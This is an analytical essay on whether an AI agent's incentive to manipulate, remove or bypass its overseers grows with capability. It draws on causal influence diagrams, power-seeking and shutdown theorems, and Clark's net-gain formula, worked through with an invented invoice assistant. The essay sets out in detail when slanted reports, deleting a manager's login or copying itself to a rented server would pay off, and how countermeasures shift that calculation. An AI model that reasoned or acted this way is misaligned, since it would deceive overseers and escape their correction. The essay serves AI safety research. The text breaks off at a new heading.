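# How an AI agent's incentive to manipulate its overseers can rise and fall with its influence

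## Background: oversight, influence and incentives

An AI agent is a system that acts towards an objective over many steps, using tools and making choices. Most people who run one can inspect it, correct it, retrain it or switch it off. An overseer is a person or system with that power. For example, an assistant might pay a company's supplier invoices, with the objective of getting as many valid invoices as possible paid by the end of the year. Every Friday it writes a report for a manager, who can change its settings or switch it off if the error rate worries her. A shutdown in March would leave most of the year's invoices unpaid, which is a worse outcome under the assistant's objective.

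The assistant could act on that by interfering with oversight, which means doing anything that makes oversight less likely to operate or less well informed. Interference comes in three kinds. Manipulation works through what the manager believes or wants, and leaves her with every formal power she had. For example, the assistant could leave its mistakes out of the Friday report, or persuade her that reading it wastes her time. Removal takes away her ability to intervene, however much she wants to, as it would if the assistant deleted her login to the control panel. In bypass, the assistant makes her powers irrelevant without removing them. It could copy itself to a rented server, with its own access to the company's bank account, and continue from there. Her switch would still work, but it would only turn off a copy that no longer matters.

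If the assistant makes fewer errors and accurately reports this, the manager has good reason not to switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), an analysis of how a goal-directed agent would weigh the possibility of human override, calls this trust. It reserves "capture" for cases where the agent has degraded the overseers' information, options or ability to coordinate. The paper also lists plain compliance and making oneself indispensable as possible responses to oversight. Making oneself indispensable can be a form of trust or capture, since an assistant might do it through good work that the manager can see or by letting the old payment software decay.

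Much writing on AI safety assumes that an agent's incentive to interfere with its overseers only grows as the agent becomes more capable. Checking this assumption requires distinguishing several things that are often conflated.

### Capability, influence, incentive and behaviour

Capability is how well an agent can achieve results, including its planning, knowledge and skill. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a rough test by which a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried. Influence is how far an agent's actions can change what its overseers see, want or do, and it depends on position and access as well as on capability. A clumsy assistant that holds the administrator password has a great deal of influence, while an excellent report writer has none over a manager who never opens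 the reports and relies on the bank's statements instead.

An agent has an incentive to interfere when interfering serves its objective better than complying, whether or not it acts on this. The net gain is the expected value of interfering minus the expected value of complying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager will switch the assistant off this year in the ordinary course of things, and that a shutdown would cost 1,000 invoices. The assistant's standing loss, meaning what it expects to lose from the ordinary chance of intervention, is then 100 invoices. A slanted report would cut the chance to 4% and so save 60. But making the slanted version consistent takes time, in which the assistant could have paid 20 invoices. The net gain is 40, and the incentive exists. (This leaves out the chance that she notices the slant, which any serious calculation has to include.)

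If the same care meant 80 fewer invoices, the net gain would be −20. The assistant's objective would still fare better with less oversight, but no action available to the assistant would produce a net gain. Clark calls this a "regret" rather than an incentive. The distinction is easy to miss because writers on oversight often show that the standing loss is positive and then write as if they had shown that interference produces a net gain.

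AI systems probably often influence their overseers already without having an incentive to manipulate them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These systems changed what their overseers believed, but the findings don't require that the systems stood to gain from it. The invoice assistant could be in the same position if the company kept an identical assistant on standby and the objective counted invoices no matter which of the two paid them. Smooth reports would still lull the manager, but the assistant would gain nothing by lulling her, because a shutdown would not lower the count.

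An agent can also have an incentive to manipulate its overseers without acting on it. The assistant may never think of slanting its report, or its training may have made candour a habit that persists even when it works against the assistant. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, count incentives as only some of the forces that shape what an agent does, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put twelve models through the same simulated job, 20 runs each. One model secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, while ten models never did. These results don't show whether the models differed in what they stood to gain or only in whether they acted on it. The model with the most covert sabotage was also the one that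 most often voiced a suspicion that it was in a test.

Overseers also cannot infer an incentive to manipulate from behaviour alone. A report that omits errors, for example, may come from a fault in the software that compiles it. To infer an incentive from the behaviour they observe, overseers need to know the agent's objective and the options it had.

Researchers who test models often also use the concept of propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model can know how to do something and still refrain. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models in agent tasks under pressure, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity, so more capable models were not inherently safer. This finding about behavior does not settle how the net gain from interfering varies with capability, because a model's tendencies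 can diverge from what would best serve its objective.

A model's answers to questions about how it would behave are a separate kind of evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast two inputs. The first is a short prompt with the news that the model will be replaced tomorrow and a direct question about whether it will secretly copy itself. The second is what an agent in that position would really receive in a workplace: lunch plans, a fire-safety document and, somewhere in the middle, a cheerful email about the new version. They argue that answers to the first are unlikely to represent conduct in the second, but concede that the evidence so far is preliminary.

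### Control incentives in causal influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams give the most precise account of what it means for an agent to have an incentive to affect something. In these graphs, arrows stand for causal effects, and nodes stand for the agent's decisions, chance events, or utilities, which measure how well the agent is meeting its objective.

The invoice case needs four nodes in a row. The first is a decision node for what the assistant writes in the report. The second and third are chance nodes for the manager's belief about the error rate and whether she switches the assistant off. The last is a utility node for the number of invoices paid by the end of the year. An arrow leads from each node to the next, and another goes directly from the report to the invoices, because time spent on the report is not spent paying invoices.

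Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define a control incentive on a variable $X$ roughly as follows. Start from a policy that is best for the agent. Leave the agent's actual decision alone, but let $X$ take the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If this changes expected utility in at least one situation that can really arise, and if the same is true of every best policy, the agent has a control incentive on $X$. In symbols the condition is

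$$E[U_{X_d} \mid c] \neq E[U \mid c],$$

where $c$ is what the agent knows when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when only $X$ responds to the switch to $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive version. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is a control incentive on $X$.

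The definition requires that the agent has both a motive for control and the means to exert it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had earlier defined an "intervention incentive" to cover anything the agent would benefit from controlling if it could. Carey and colleagues object that, by that earlier standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way of doing so.

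The newer definition has a simple graphical test. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses the name "instrumental control incentive", proves that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that there is never an incentive without such a path. Completeness means only that, where there is a path, at least one way of filling in the numbers produces an incentive.

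And the numbers are not in the graph. A graph fixes only which things affect which; it takes a model to add the probabilities and the payoffs. Here are three models of the same four nodes:

- With the figures above, the slanted report saves 60 invoices and costs 20, for a net gain of 40.
- If the company would have a replacement running within weeks, so that a shutdown costs only 100 invoices, the slanted report saves 6 and still costs 20. The net gain is −14.
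- If the manager never opens the report, slanting it saves nothing and the net gain is −20.

The graph test gives the same result, "possible", for all the models, and even the full definition only partly distinguishes them. In the third model, the assistant has no control incentive on the manager's belief. In the second it has one, because a change in her belief would by itself still be worth 6 invoices, even though slanting the report would leave the assistant worse off overall. The definition requires only that utility would differ, regardless of how much, in which direction, or what the assistant would lose by causing the change. Having a control incentive on an overseer's belief is therefore a weaker condition than having an incentive to manipulate her.

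The path test also does not separate honesty from manipulation. Clark draws a similar diagram with nodes for the agent's policy, its conduct, what the overseer observes, what she decides, and the outcome. An agent that behaves well and lets the overseer see it affects the outcome through her observation just as much as one that falsifies the record, so both pass the test. Clark therefore asks about a direct arrow from policy to observation that skips conduct. The agent is relying on trust if it would do no worse were the overseer's observations always truthful, and Clark calls it capture if the agent's best policy gains from setting what she sees independently of what it did. The arrow is in the diagram by assumption, so whether a real agent has such a channel, and whether it gains by using it, must be established separately.

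Graphs are good at ruling incentives out. Carey and colleagues give the example of a social media system that earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects users' opinions, which affect their clicks, so the system can have an incentive to control opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Changing users' opinions then no longer affects reward, so the control incentive is gone whatever numbers are used in the graph. They warn, however, that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as its proxy. Leaving an arrow out of the graph can also mean assuming that the agent cannot affect something. That assumption may fail for a more capable agent, or for the same agent with wider access, so a graph that was right for last year's assistant may be missing an arrow for this year's.

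### Monotonic, hump-shaped and U-shaped relationships

Since graphs leave size open, the way an incentive changes as agents improve has to come from the net gain itself. A relationship is monotonic if it never turns round: as capability rises, the net gain only rises (or stays level), or only falls. It is hump-shaped if the net gain is low or absent at both ends of the range and higher in the middle, and U-shaped if it is higher at both ends and low or absent in the middle. With invented figures for the invoice assistant, in invoices per year:

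| Capability | Monotonic (rising) | Hump-shaped | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −20 | −20 | 30 |
| Middle | 10 | 40 | −20 |
| High | 60 | −10 | 50 |

An assistant has an incentive to interfere if its figure is above zero. In the middle column of figures, only the middling assistant does. That could happen if the weakest assistant cannot fool the manager, the middling one can, and the best one makes so few mistakes that it has nothing worth hiding. If every figure in that column were 30 higher, the figures would still rise and then fall, but all three assistants would have an incentive to interfere.

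The same agents can also show different patterns depending on which variable orders the table's rows. If the rows are ordered by influence instead of capability, a promotion that gives the assistant the administrator password moves it down the table without making it more skilled.

Psychologists who design tests have long used both rising and hump-shaped curves, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) apply both to AI models in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their framework, more capability never lowers a model's chance of success on a task, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. One of their test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so the success curve is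 hump-shaped, with its peak at a moderate level of risk aversion.

Their formula for the hump is, up to a scaling factor, a product of two S-shaped curves,

$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \times \sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $a$ sets how steep the curves are, and $\sigma$ climbs from 0 to 1. The first factor rises as $\theta$ passes the lower limit $b_l$, and the second falls as it passes the upper limit $b_u$. Move the upper limit off towards infinity and the second factor drops out, which leaves an ordinary rising curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are modelling success on tasks, so none of this is evidence about the incentive to interfere. The arithmetic carries over all the same: if the upper limit lies far beyond the range that anyone has measured, a hump and a steady rise look alike.

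The table shows the same problem. In both of the first two columns, the net gain goes from negative to positive between the low and middle assistants, so someone who tests only those two cannot tell which column they are in. In the hump-shaped column, someone who tests only the low and high assistants finds no incentive in either and may wrongly conclude that the middle one has none.

That leaves two questions. What would make the net gain from interfering rise and then fall as an agent's capability or influence grows, rather than keep rising? And if it can fall, what can we infer from a test of one agent about a more or less capable one?

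## The case that the incentive grows with capability

The argument for a steadily growing incentive starts from the premise that an agent can achieve almost any objective better if it stays in operation with that objective intact. Overseers can prevent this by switching the agent off or retraining it. A more capable agent understands this better and succeeds more often when it interferes with them. So the more capable the agent, the larger its net gain from interfering.

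The claim about objectives is part of a wider thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as the thesis's most prominent advocates. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarized the case for survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A shutdown would hinder the invoice assistant just as much if its objective were to find errors in invoices or to haggle with suppliers.

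Shutdown is the clearest threat that overseers pose to an agent's objective. The threat from retraining is more disputed, but the argument from shutdown doesn't depend on it. If the manager retrains an assistant to minimise spending, the assistant will pay fewer invoices, which is a bad result by its present objective. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards keeping the desires they have, even if those desires were picked at random. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

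Capability matters because an agent needs knowledge and skill to resist shutdown. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, compares it with an imaginary agent that knows about its off-switch and can disable it. Whether that agent shuts down also depends on its own goals.

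Beyond that point, more skill increases the net gain from interference. The assistant's slanted report had a net gain of 40 invoices. A more skilful writer might cut the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 1% while giving up only 5 invoices, for a net gain of 85. If the better assistant also works twice as fast, so that a shutdown would mean losing 2,000 invoices instead of 1,000, the net gain is 175.

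### Theorems about keeping options open

Several theorists have tried to prove the claim about objectives. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states and collects a reward at each step. The agent's objective is a list of rewards, one for each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

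In Turner and colleagues' running example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go to a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has further states to move between. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 3 and no other state has more than 2, so shutting down is best. If the 3 is swapped with the reward of a state in either room where the agent can stay, a reasonably patient agent does better to go there. There is more than one such state but only one shutdown state, so more of the ways to rearrange the same rewards favour staying in operation than shutting down. Turner and colleagues describe this by saying that "most" reward functions favour staying in operation.

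They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it at a state $s$ by

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent didn't control. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

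The proofs assume a finite environment with a particular symmetry, in which the part with more options contains a copy of the part with fewer. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally, which Turner and colleagues use as a stand-in for high intelligence, so their model can't compare weaker agents with stronger ones. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the optimality assumption and showed that similar tendencies arise in any "retargetable" decision-maker, roughly one whose choices can be redirected by changing its target.

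However, training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals, so a count over every reward function may be a poor guide to a trained agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) narrow the count to goals that fit the training, meaning goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, training levels always had the coin at the end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training, and when a test put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

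Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. The proof goes in steps:

- Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown best. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can return to certain other states often enough for their discounted visits to add up to more than one.
- For shutdown to be best all the same, its reward must be higher than the reward of each of those states.
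- Swap the shutdown reward with that of any one of them, and shutdown is no longer best. The altered goal still fits the training, because the agent met neither state there.
- With $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least $n/(n+1)$, or 90% if there are nine such states.

The share rises with the discount factor, since a more patient agent has more states worth returning to. The result depends on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar state. The agent must have learned a goal, and each goal that fits the training must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, no reward can be negative, and the discount factor must be high. The agent must also be unable to get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training.

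### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley proves three theorems about agents "manipulating" a shutdown button, without needing to count goals. He uses the term broadly, for misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and copies of the agent on other servers, so it includes manipulation, removal and bypass.

In Thornley's First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions use up no resources and change only the probability of a press. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Thornley also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and doesn't care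 about shifts of probability between prospects it ranks equally. The most important assumption for safety is that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself.

That leaves open whether useful agents will care about the button at all. The Second Theorem suggests that they often will if their preferences are transitive, independent of the other options, and complete, meaning that they never find two prospects incomparable. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts and which prefers five facts to four, four to three and so on down to none, in both a short life and a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30.

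The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to control the button. It keeps the assumptions of the Second and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when a press comes. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step. If a press would end its work before that step, it will also give up 50 facts to prevent the press, because it then gets the 101. An agent patient enough to trade 90 facts for the same 101 would give up as many as 90 to prevent the press. Thornley concludes that more patient agents will give up more to control the button, and that patience is hard to do without because an impatient agent isn't much use.

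This is the closest the formal results come to showing a growing incentive. The support is only partial, because patience is a matter of how much an agent values the future, which is separate from how far ahead it plans, and an agent can gain knowledge and skill without becoming more patient. The theorem also implies that a patient agent that expects its future to go badly will give up more to be switched off. And an agent's net gain from tampering depends on how much it must actually give up, as well as how much it would be willing to. Thornley writes that the key question for anyone who wants to build impatient agents is whether people can keep what tampering requires an agent to give up above what it is willing to give up.

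Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training agents to dislike tampering. The agent might learn to avoid only the particular tricks that came up in training, and a more inventive agent would find others. The dislike might also be too weak to hold when an unusually good opportunity appears. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog would rather eat what he has found on a walk, but he drops it when his owner tells him to. An agent that cares about people's preferences may likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. This answers Thornley only if the agent cares about such requests, and developers who can't yet read an agent's goals can't easily check whether it does.

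### Why risk can rise faster than the incentive

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, breaks the growth in risk into parts. One is the chance that a model is "egregiously misaligned", meaning that it strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Redwood Research expects this chance to rise as models do more reasoning that people can't read, and as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Another is the opportunity to act, which grows as companies give better models more work, wider access and less checking because doing so is productive. More capable misaligned models could also achieve more, from quietly sabotaging safety research to escaping the company's control and, with much greater capability, taking over.

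Redwood Research roughly estimates the total risk for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Models that triple the pace of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for models that increase the pace tenfold, and to 25% for models just able to automate the research fully. Redwood describes these guesses as very uncertain.

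Overall risk can grow without any change in a model's incentive to interfere with oversight, because none of the parts that make up the risk measures the model's net gain from interfering. If the company extends the assistant's access from one supplier's account to all of them, the same slanted report can hide far larger losses, even if the assistant gains no more by slanting it. The incentive can also exist when overall risk is low. Redwood Research expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is large, so a model may have reason to interfere when it can't yet do much damage.

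The claim about the chance of misalignment is also open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that systems carry the wrong goal into new situations less often as they become more capable and encounter more variety. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model understands the objection, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do at work, for the reasons Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give about questionnaires.

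### A common tendency need not be a growing one

The theorems about options and learned goals count how many goals favour staying in operation, not how much an agent with a given goal would gain by interfering. If nine goals in ten favour avoiding shutdown, that share could stay the same while the typical gain shrinks from a thousand invoices to one as agents improve. Turner and colleagues write that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. Krakovna and Kramar show that the share in their result rises with patience, but they don't show that the gain rises too.

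Predicting what agents will want by counting states also has problems. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this result would give us an easy way to make agents harmless. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we give up the idea that counting states lets us predict what agents will want. I see no other response within the theorem itself, which treats every state as a separate thing to value.

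Thorstad raises a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. He argues that models, like people, learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, which makes some of these goals far likelier than others. For example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if albino snakes never came up in their upbringing. Thorstad accepts the narrower worry that training may include too few shutdown requests for the right lesson to carry over. Tarsney argues that default tendencies still matter because, if most goals favour seeking power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. He is unsure how hard removing it will be.

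Gallow's objections concern what the tendency favours. He grants that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, he also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but denies that this amounts to a bias towards disempowering people. An agent that disempowers people may lose options, because it then has fewer others to deal with. The invoice assistant, for instance, might need the manager to settle a dispute with a supplier. Wanting to have options later is also a weaker preference than wanting to make them as secure as possible. Gallow adds that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is worth having by definition.

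Tarsney replies that a simple definition can still have consequences. He models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every prospect the other does, plus others. An agent whose final goals are unknown is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra prospects extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually counts as more powerful, since a surviving agent could always do nothing.

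Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking by power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Which of two positions is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it can rule that one out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because the first gives it only a one-in-nine chance.

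The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This is the best support in Tarsney's analysis for linking the incentive to capability, because only a very capable agent, or one in an extraordinary position, could have such a chance. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power and for agents that would have to sacrifice too much to seek it. In a world with many strong rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power, he thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

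An agent can also gain power without its overseers losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from anyone else. An assistant whose manager approves whatever it asks for is in a similar position, and has little to gain by deleting her login. The earlier calculations for the invoice assistant did not allow for such a manager, because they kept the ordinary chance of a shutdown at 10% however good the assistant's work became.

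## The net gain from interfering and how it can change sign twice

An assistant that gets better at slanting its reports usually gets better at paying invoices too. It makes fewer errors, so the manager has less reason to switch it off, and it may become able to operate without the company. Some of these changes raise the net gain from interfering and others lower it. Clark gives a formula with a separate term for each, so we can compare their effects.

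### Clark's comparison of responses

Clark measures each response to oversight against compliance. An agent that complies expects to lose $d$, its standing loss. If it interferes instead, there are three possible results:

- The attempt succeeds, with probability $q$, and the agent recovers an amount $\Delta$ of its standing loss.
- The attempt provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, with probability $p$. The agent loses $d'$ where it had expected to lose $d$, so it is worse off by $d' - d$.
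- The attempt fails without anyone noticing, and the agent's prospects stay as they were. Clark thinks slow campaigns of persuasion are most likely to fail in this way.

The agent pays the cost of the attempt, $c$, whatever happens. Its net gain over complying is therefore

$$R = q\Delta - c - p(d' - d).$$

The slanted report that gained the assistant 40 invoices is the special case in which success is certain and nobody can catch it ($q = 1$, $p = 0$, $\Delta = 60$, $c = 20$). Clark assumes that the agent loses at least as much from a provoked intervention as from an ordinary one. Since $d$ is the loss from an ordinary intervention multiplied by a probability below one, $d'$ is always larger than $d$, so getting caught always leaves the agent worse off.

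Manipulation can recover only part of $d$, because overseers differ and some will intervene whatever the agent tells the others. Removal recovers all of it, but the agent may lose what the removed people supplied, such as electricity, hardware and maintenance. If those inputs are worth more to the agent than $d$, removal is worse than complying, even when the attempt uses no resources and is certain to succeed. This dependence protects humanity as a whole better than it protects individual overseers, because an agent loses very little by locking out one manager. The risk of failure is what deters the agent from removing individual overseers. Clark assumes that a failed attempt rarely goes unnoticed, so that $p$ is about $1 - q$, and that it provokes the harshest response.

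Bypass also recovers the whole of $d$, but the agent must then provide for itself everything that people used to provide. Clark calls the price of this self-sufficiency $S_b$ (written $S$ from here on) and charges it on every attempt, successful or not:

$$R_{\text{bypass}} = qd - c - p(d' - d) - S.$$

Clark expects $S$ to fall as agents become more capable.

The most important assumption is that the agent sees no corrective value in oversight, meaning it doesn't expect an intervention to teach it anything about its objective or to catch a mistake it would otherwise make. An assistant that expected the manager to catch its duplicate payments might do better with her oversight than without it, and $d$ could then be negative.

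Clark also assumes that the agent maximises expected value. That requires complete preferences, so the formula doesn't cover an agent that finds some prospects incomparable. The comparison covers a single round with one response at a time, so it leaves out an agent that lulls the manager this year to lock her out next year, or one that slants its reports while copying itself elsewhere. It also treats the chance of detection as given, although overseers who discover one attempt will watch more closely for the next.

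Current AI models can work out the incentive to interfere when someone gives them the premises, though this isn't evidence that any of them reasons from those premises at work. Clark gave eight models from different developers a bare statement of the premises, including that interventions have no corrective value, and asked what follows. Each model answered up to ten times, and six of the eight usually concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. In an earlier pilot, Clark had described the override as outside the agent's control, and three models didn't reach that conclusion because they took this to mean that the agent could do nothing about the override.

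### Bypass can displace manipulation

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one-in-three chance that the manager will switch the assistant off, and that the assistant would lose 30 units from a shutdown, where a unit is, say, a hundred invoices. The standing loss $d$ is then 10. The assistant also loses 30 units if it provokes a shutdown, and it loses 1 unit whenever it tries to interfere. Successful manipulation cuts the chance of a shutdown to one in fifteen, which recovers 8 units. Only the chance of success, the chance of provoking a shutdown, and the amount the assistant must give up to be self-sufficient change with capability.

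| Capability | Manipulation: $q$, $p$ | Net gain | Bypass: $q$, $p$, $S$ | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1, 0.5 | −10.2 | 0, 0.9, 20 | −39 |
| Middle | 0.7, 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.3, 0.5, 8 | −16 |
| High | 0.9, 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.95, 0.02, 1 | 7.1 |

For manipulation at the middle level, for example, the sum is $0.7 \times 8 - 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.6$.

The weakest assistant does best to comply, because its clumsy report would probably expose it and it has no chance of running on its own. The middling assistant does best to manipulate the manager. The strongest does best to leave, because bypassing the manager recovers all 10 units, while manipulation recovers 8, and becoming self-sufficient now subtracts only 1.

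Someone who looked only for slanted reports would find them from the middling assistant but not from the weakest or the strongest. The net gain from manipulation nevertheless rises with the assistant's influence, from −10.2 to 5.8. The strongest assistant has more to gain from fooling the manager than the middling one does, and refrains only because it has a better way to interfere. The net gain from its best form of interference also rises, from 2.6 to 7.1, so the incentive to interfere never falls.

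If we interpolate linearly between the three levels, we can also estimate where the assistant's best choice changes. It starts to manipulate about four-fifths of the way from low to middle, and switches to bypass about 93% of the way from middle to high. Between about 69% and 93% of the way from middle to high, bypass already beats compliance, but the assistant gains even more by staying and deceiving the manager.

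At the lower levels, this order doesn't depend on the pessimistic figures for bypass. Clark expects $p$ to be low for bypass, because an agent that leaves will try to leave quietly. If $p$ were 2% at every level and the agent lost $S$ only when it got away, bypass would still lose 1.4 at the low level and 0.8 at the middle one.

At the highest level of influence, a small change can make manipulation more attractive than bypass. If the company reduced the payoff from self-sufficiency by just 2 units, bypass would be worth 5.1, and the assistant would do better to manipulate the manager again. Overseers who make it harder for an agent to bypass them, without improving their checks on what it tells them, may therefore cause it to return to manipulation. Threatening a harsher response would achieve little, because the strongest assistant provokes a shutdown only 2% of the time. If it lost 100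 units instead of 30 in a provoked shutdown, manipulation would still be worth 4.4 and bypass 5.7. Clark makes the related point that severity doesn't deter an agent that has already escaped. The risk that people detect its escape, together with the expense of independent infrastructure, can deter it.

Removal could also displace manipulation. If the strongest assistant had a 95% chance of locking the manager out, and a failed attempt provoked a harsher response that left it 60 worse off, removal would be worth 6. That is more than manipulation would be worth, but less than bypass.

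A real agent might also combine these responses. It could copy itself to a rented server more easily if it explained away the extra network traffic in the Friday report. A highly capable agent would then still manipulate its overseers, but as part of bypassing them rather than as its main strategy.

Clark notes that employees and contractors face a similar comparison with their employers. Removing the employer is almost never their best option, but people often make themselves hard to replace, or keep control of what their employer knows. Few could do without an employer's money and equipment, so they are in roughly the same position as the middling assistant.

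### When interfering no longer pays at all

The incentive to interfere can also disappear outright. Suppose the strongest assistant makes so few errors that the chance of a shutdown falls from one in three to one in sixty. Its standing loss is then 0.5. No form of interference can recover more than 0.5, and every form costs at least 1. With the same skill at deception as before, and recovering the same 80% of the standing loss, manipulation would give

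$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 - 0.02 \times 29.5 = -1.23.$$

Bypass would lose 2.1. The net gain from manipulation now rises from −10.2 to 2.6, then falls to −1.2, and no other kind of interference takes its place. Clark states as a general limit that no response yields a net gain once $d$ is below $c/q$. For a well-behaved agent, Clark writes, the incentive "exists in sign and vanishes in force".

Good work doesn't guarantee this result, because overseers also intervene for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. Clark mentions legal liability, precaution, competition and political pressure. The manager might replace a faultless assistant because another company offers a cheaper one, or because the board has become nervous about AI.

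A stronger assistant also loses more when someone switches it off. If it did twenty times as much work, a one-in-sixty chance of a shutdown would again mean an expected loss of 10. But it would also lose more work for any working time it spent interfering. If both losses grow in proportion to output, interfering can be worthwhile only when the chance of a shutdown is greater than the share of the threatened work that the assistant would give up to interfere. An assistant that had to give up a thirtieth of that work to slant its reports would lose more than it gained if the chance of a shutdown were one in sixty.

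Further skill could bring the incentive back. If the standing loss stayed at 0.5 while the direct loss from manipulating fell to 0.1 and the chance of provoking a shutdown fell to 0.2%, interfering would bring a small net gain of 0.2. Reliability therefore removes the incentive only while the direct loss or the risk of shutdown remains high enough.

A low standing loss can also result from manipulation. In the worked example, a successful campaign cuts $d$ from 10 to 2. If the strongest assistant ran the same campaign again, it could recover only 1.6, for a net gain of −0.12. Clark observes that the incentive is weakest where the agent has already managed its overseers successfully. A manager who learns that a very capable assistant has nothing to gain by deceiving her would therefore want to know why she is so unlikely to intervene.

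#### When cooperation offers more

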